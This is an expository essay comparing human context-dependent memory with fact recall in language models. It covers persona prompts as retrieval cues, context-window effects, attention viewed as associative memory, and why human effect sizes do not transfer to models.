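People forget as time passes and as they learn other things. A model's weights don't change between training and a test, so the time between learning and recall should make no difference. A fact that the model fails to retrieve on Monday will be just as hard to retrieve on Friday if the input is the same. This makes models easier to test, but it also means that some of what theories of human memory explain doesn't occur in them.

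Further fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and a long conversation, which changes the text in the context window, can both take the place of later experience. In the larger test by Cao and colleagues, earlier questions stayed in the window as new ones were added. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91 per cent in the early questions to 67 per cent in the last ones because it accepted more false pairs. A long conversation therefore resembles a human memory session more closely than a series of new conversations does.

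### A cue that is also an instruction

A persona prompt can help a model recall information, much as being underwater can help a diver remember a word, but it can also be an instruction to answer like someone who never learned that information. This is probably the most serious problem for the comparison with divers, because different answers under different personas don't necessarily reflect a difference in memory.

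The best reply is that some human cases have the same problem. A patient's belief that one identity cannot know another's past may work much like an instruction. Researchers in these studies dealt with this by comparing the patients with actors who had been instructed to pretend.

The same control would be useful for models. An experimenter could tell the plain assistant to pretend not to know certain facts, then compare its errors with Clio's. If the pretending assistant avoids correct answers on a multiple-choice test and Clio scores at chance, pretence of that kind doesn't explain her errors. Testing facts that the character ought to know, as proposed for Darwin, would also help.

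### Text that the model can still read

In most of the tests by Janik and by Cao and colleagues, the study list was still in the context window when the question arrived, as if a diver were holding the word list while answering. These tests therefore did not involve the weights in the way a test of learned facts would. As Janik points out, the model has all the preceding text available at once, so it has nothing to preserve over time.

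However, a diver with the list in his hand would rarely make mistakes, and the models made many. GPT-J failed to recall facts from only a few sentences earlier, and GPT-4.1 accepted half of the false pairs when each object appeared in 20 facts. A person checking a written list would look up the object and see that the pair was not there, but the model seems to have relied partly on how familiar the object and place were. Calling this "reading" correctly describes where the information is, but makes the process sound more reliable than it is.

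### Prompts as retrieval cues

Some researchers think the resemblance goes deeper, because the calculation a model performs on its context window is a kind of memory retrieval. An associative memory can recover a whole item from part of it, as a few notes can bring back a song. A Hopfield network is a simple mathematical version that stores patterns of numbers. When it receives an incomplete pattern, it moves towards the most similar stored one.

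Jiachen Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, shows that a modern form of this network performs essentially the same calculation as attention, the operation by which a language model uses earlier text. It works in three steps:

1. The model turns the current position in the text into a query, and compares it with a pattern for each earlier position. Each comparison gives a similarity score, *s*.
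2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of item *i* is e^*s*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*s* over all the items, so a small lead in similarity becomes a large lead in influence.
3. It adds the patterns together in proportion to their shares, and this mixture affects the next word.

Suppose the relevant item has a score of 3 and every other item has a score of 1. With two other items, the relevant one gets 79 per cent of the total. With nine others, it gets 45 per cent. If the text then repeats the relevant item once, the two copies together get 62 per cent. A cue therefore works best when it matches one item much better than the rest, and it works less well as more items compete. This is close to what psychologists find when many words share a single context.

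The mathematics covers less than the comparison suggests. In Zhao's equations, the model retrieves patterns from the text in its context window, and the weights determine how it compares them. The equations do not show that a model finds a fact in its weights in the same way. Zhao's experiments were mostly about how to choose worked examples for a prompt. Better examples raised one model's score on a grammar task from 71.2 to 73.9, which shows that the choice of cue matters but not that the cue retrieves facts.

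The experiment with capitals is better evidence that a prompt can cue facts stored in the weights, because copying a hidden state from a question about one country helped the model recall the capital of another.

Cao and colleagues' results also suggest what kind of associative memory a model has. In one theory of human memory, a cue's limited support is divided among the facts linked to it, so true pairs become harder to recognise as the cue is linked to more facts. In another, people judge familiarity by adding up how well a question matches everything they have stored, so extra links make false pairs more tempting. GPT-4.1's errors fit the second theory. If personas work the same way, teaching Clio hundreds of facts might not make her forget any of them, but could make her more likely to mix them up.

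### Which predictions carry over

Some predictions about people seem to apply to models, but the evidence mostly comes from changes of wording or from text in the context window. Few of them have had a direct test with personas:

| Prediction from human memory | How well it carries over |
|---|---|
| Cues present during learning help recall later | Well for wording in small models, but uncertain for personas |
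| A context shared by many facts is a weak cue for each | Plausible, though GPT-4.1 mixed facts up and did not lose them |
| Learning in varied contexts makes recall more flexible | Well, since practice in several wordings helped with new ones |
| A strong cue in the question reduces the effect of context | Plausible, since an irrelevant passage did no harm in small models |
| The beginning and end of a list are easiest to recall | In GPT-J, but not in GPT-4.1's recognition of short lists |
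| People forget as time passes | Not for facts in the weights, unless further training changes them |

The average size of the human effect, a Cohen's *d* of 0.3, cannot be applied to models. Cohen's *d* depends on the spread of the scores, and much of that spread in human experiments comes from differences between people, which are absent when one model is tested repeatedly. If a persona lowered recall by 1 percentage point and the scores of repeated tests had a standard deviation of half a point, *d* would be 2, several times the human average, although hardly any user would notice the change. Researchers should therefore report the effect of a persona in percentage points, and compare it with the human average only if they have measured the spread across many different models.
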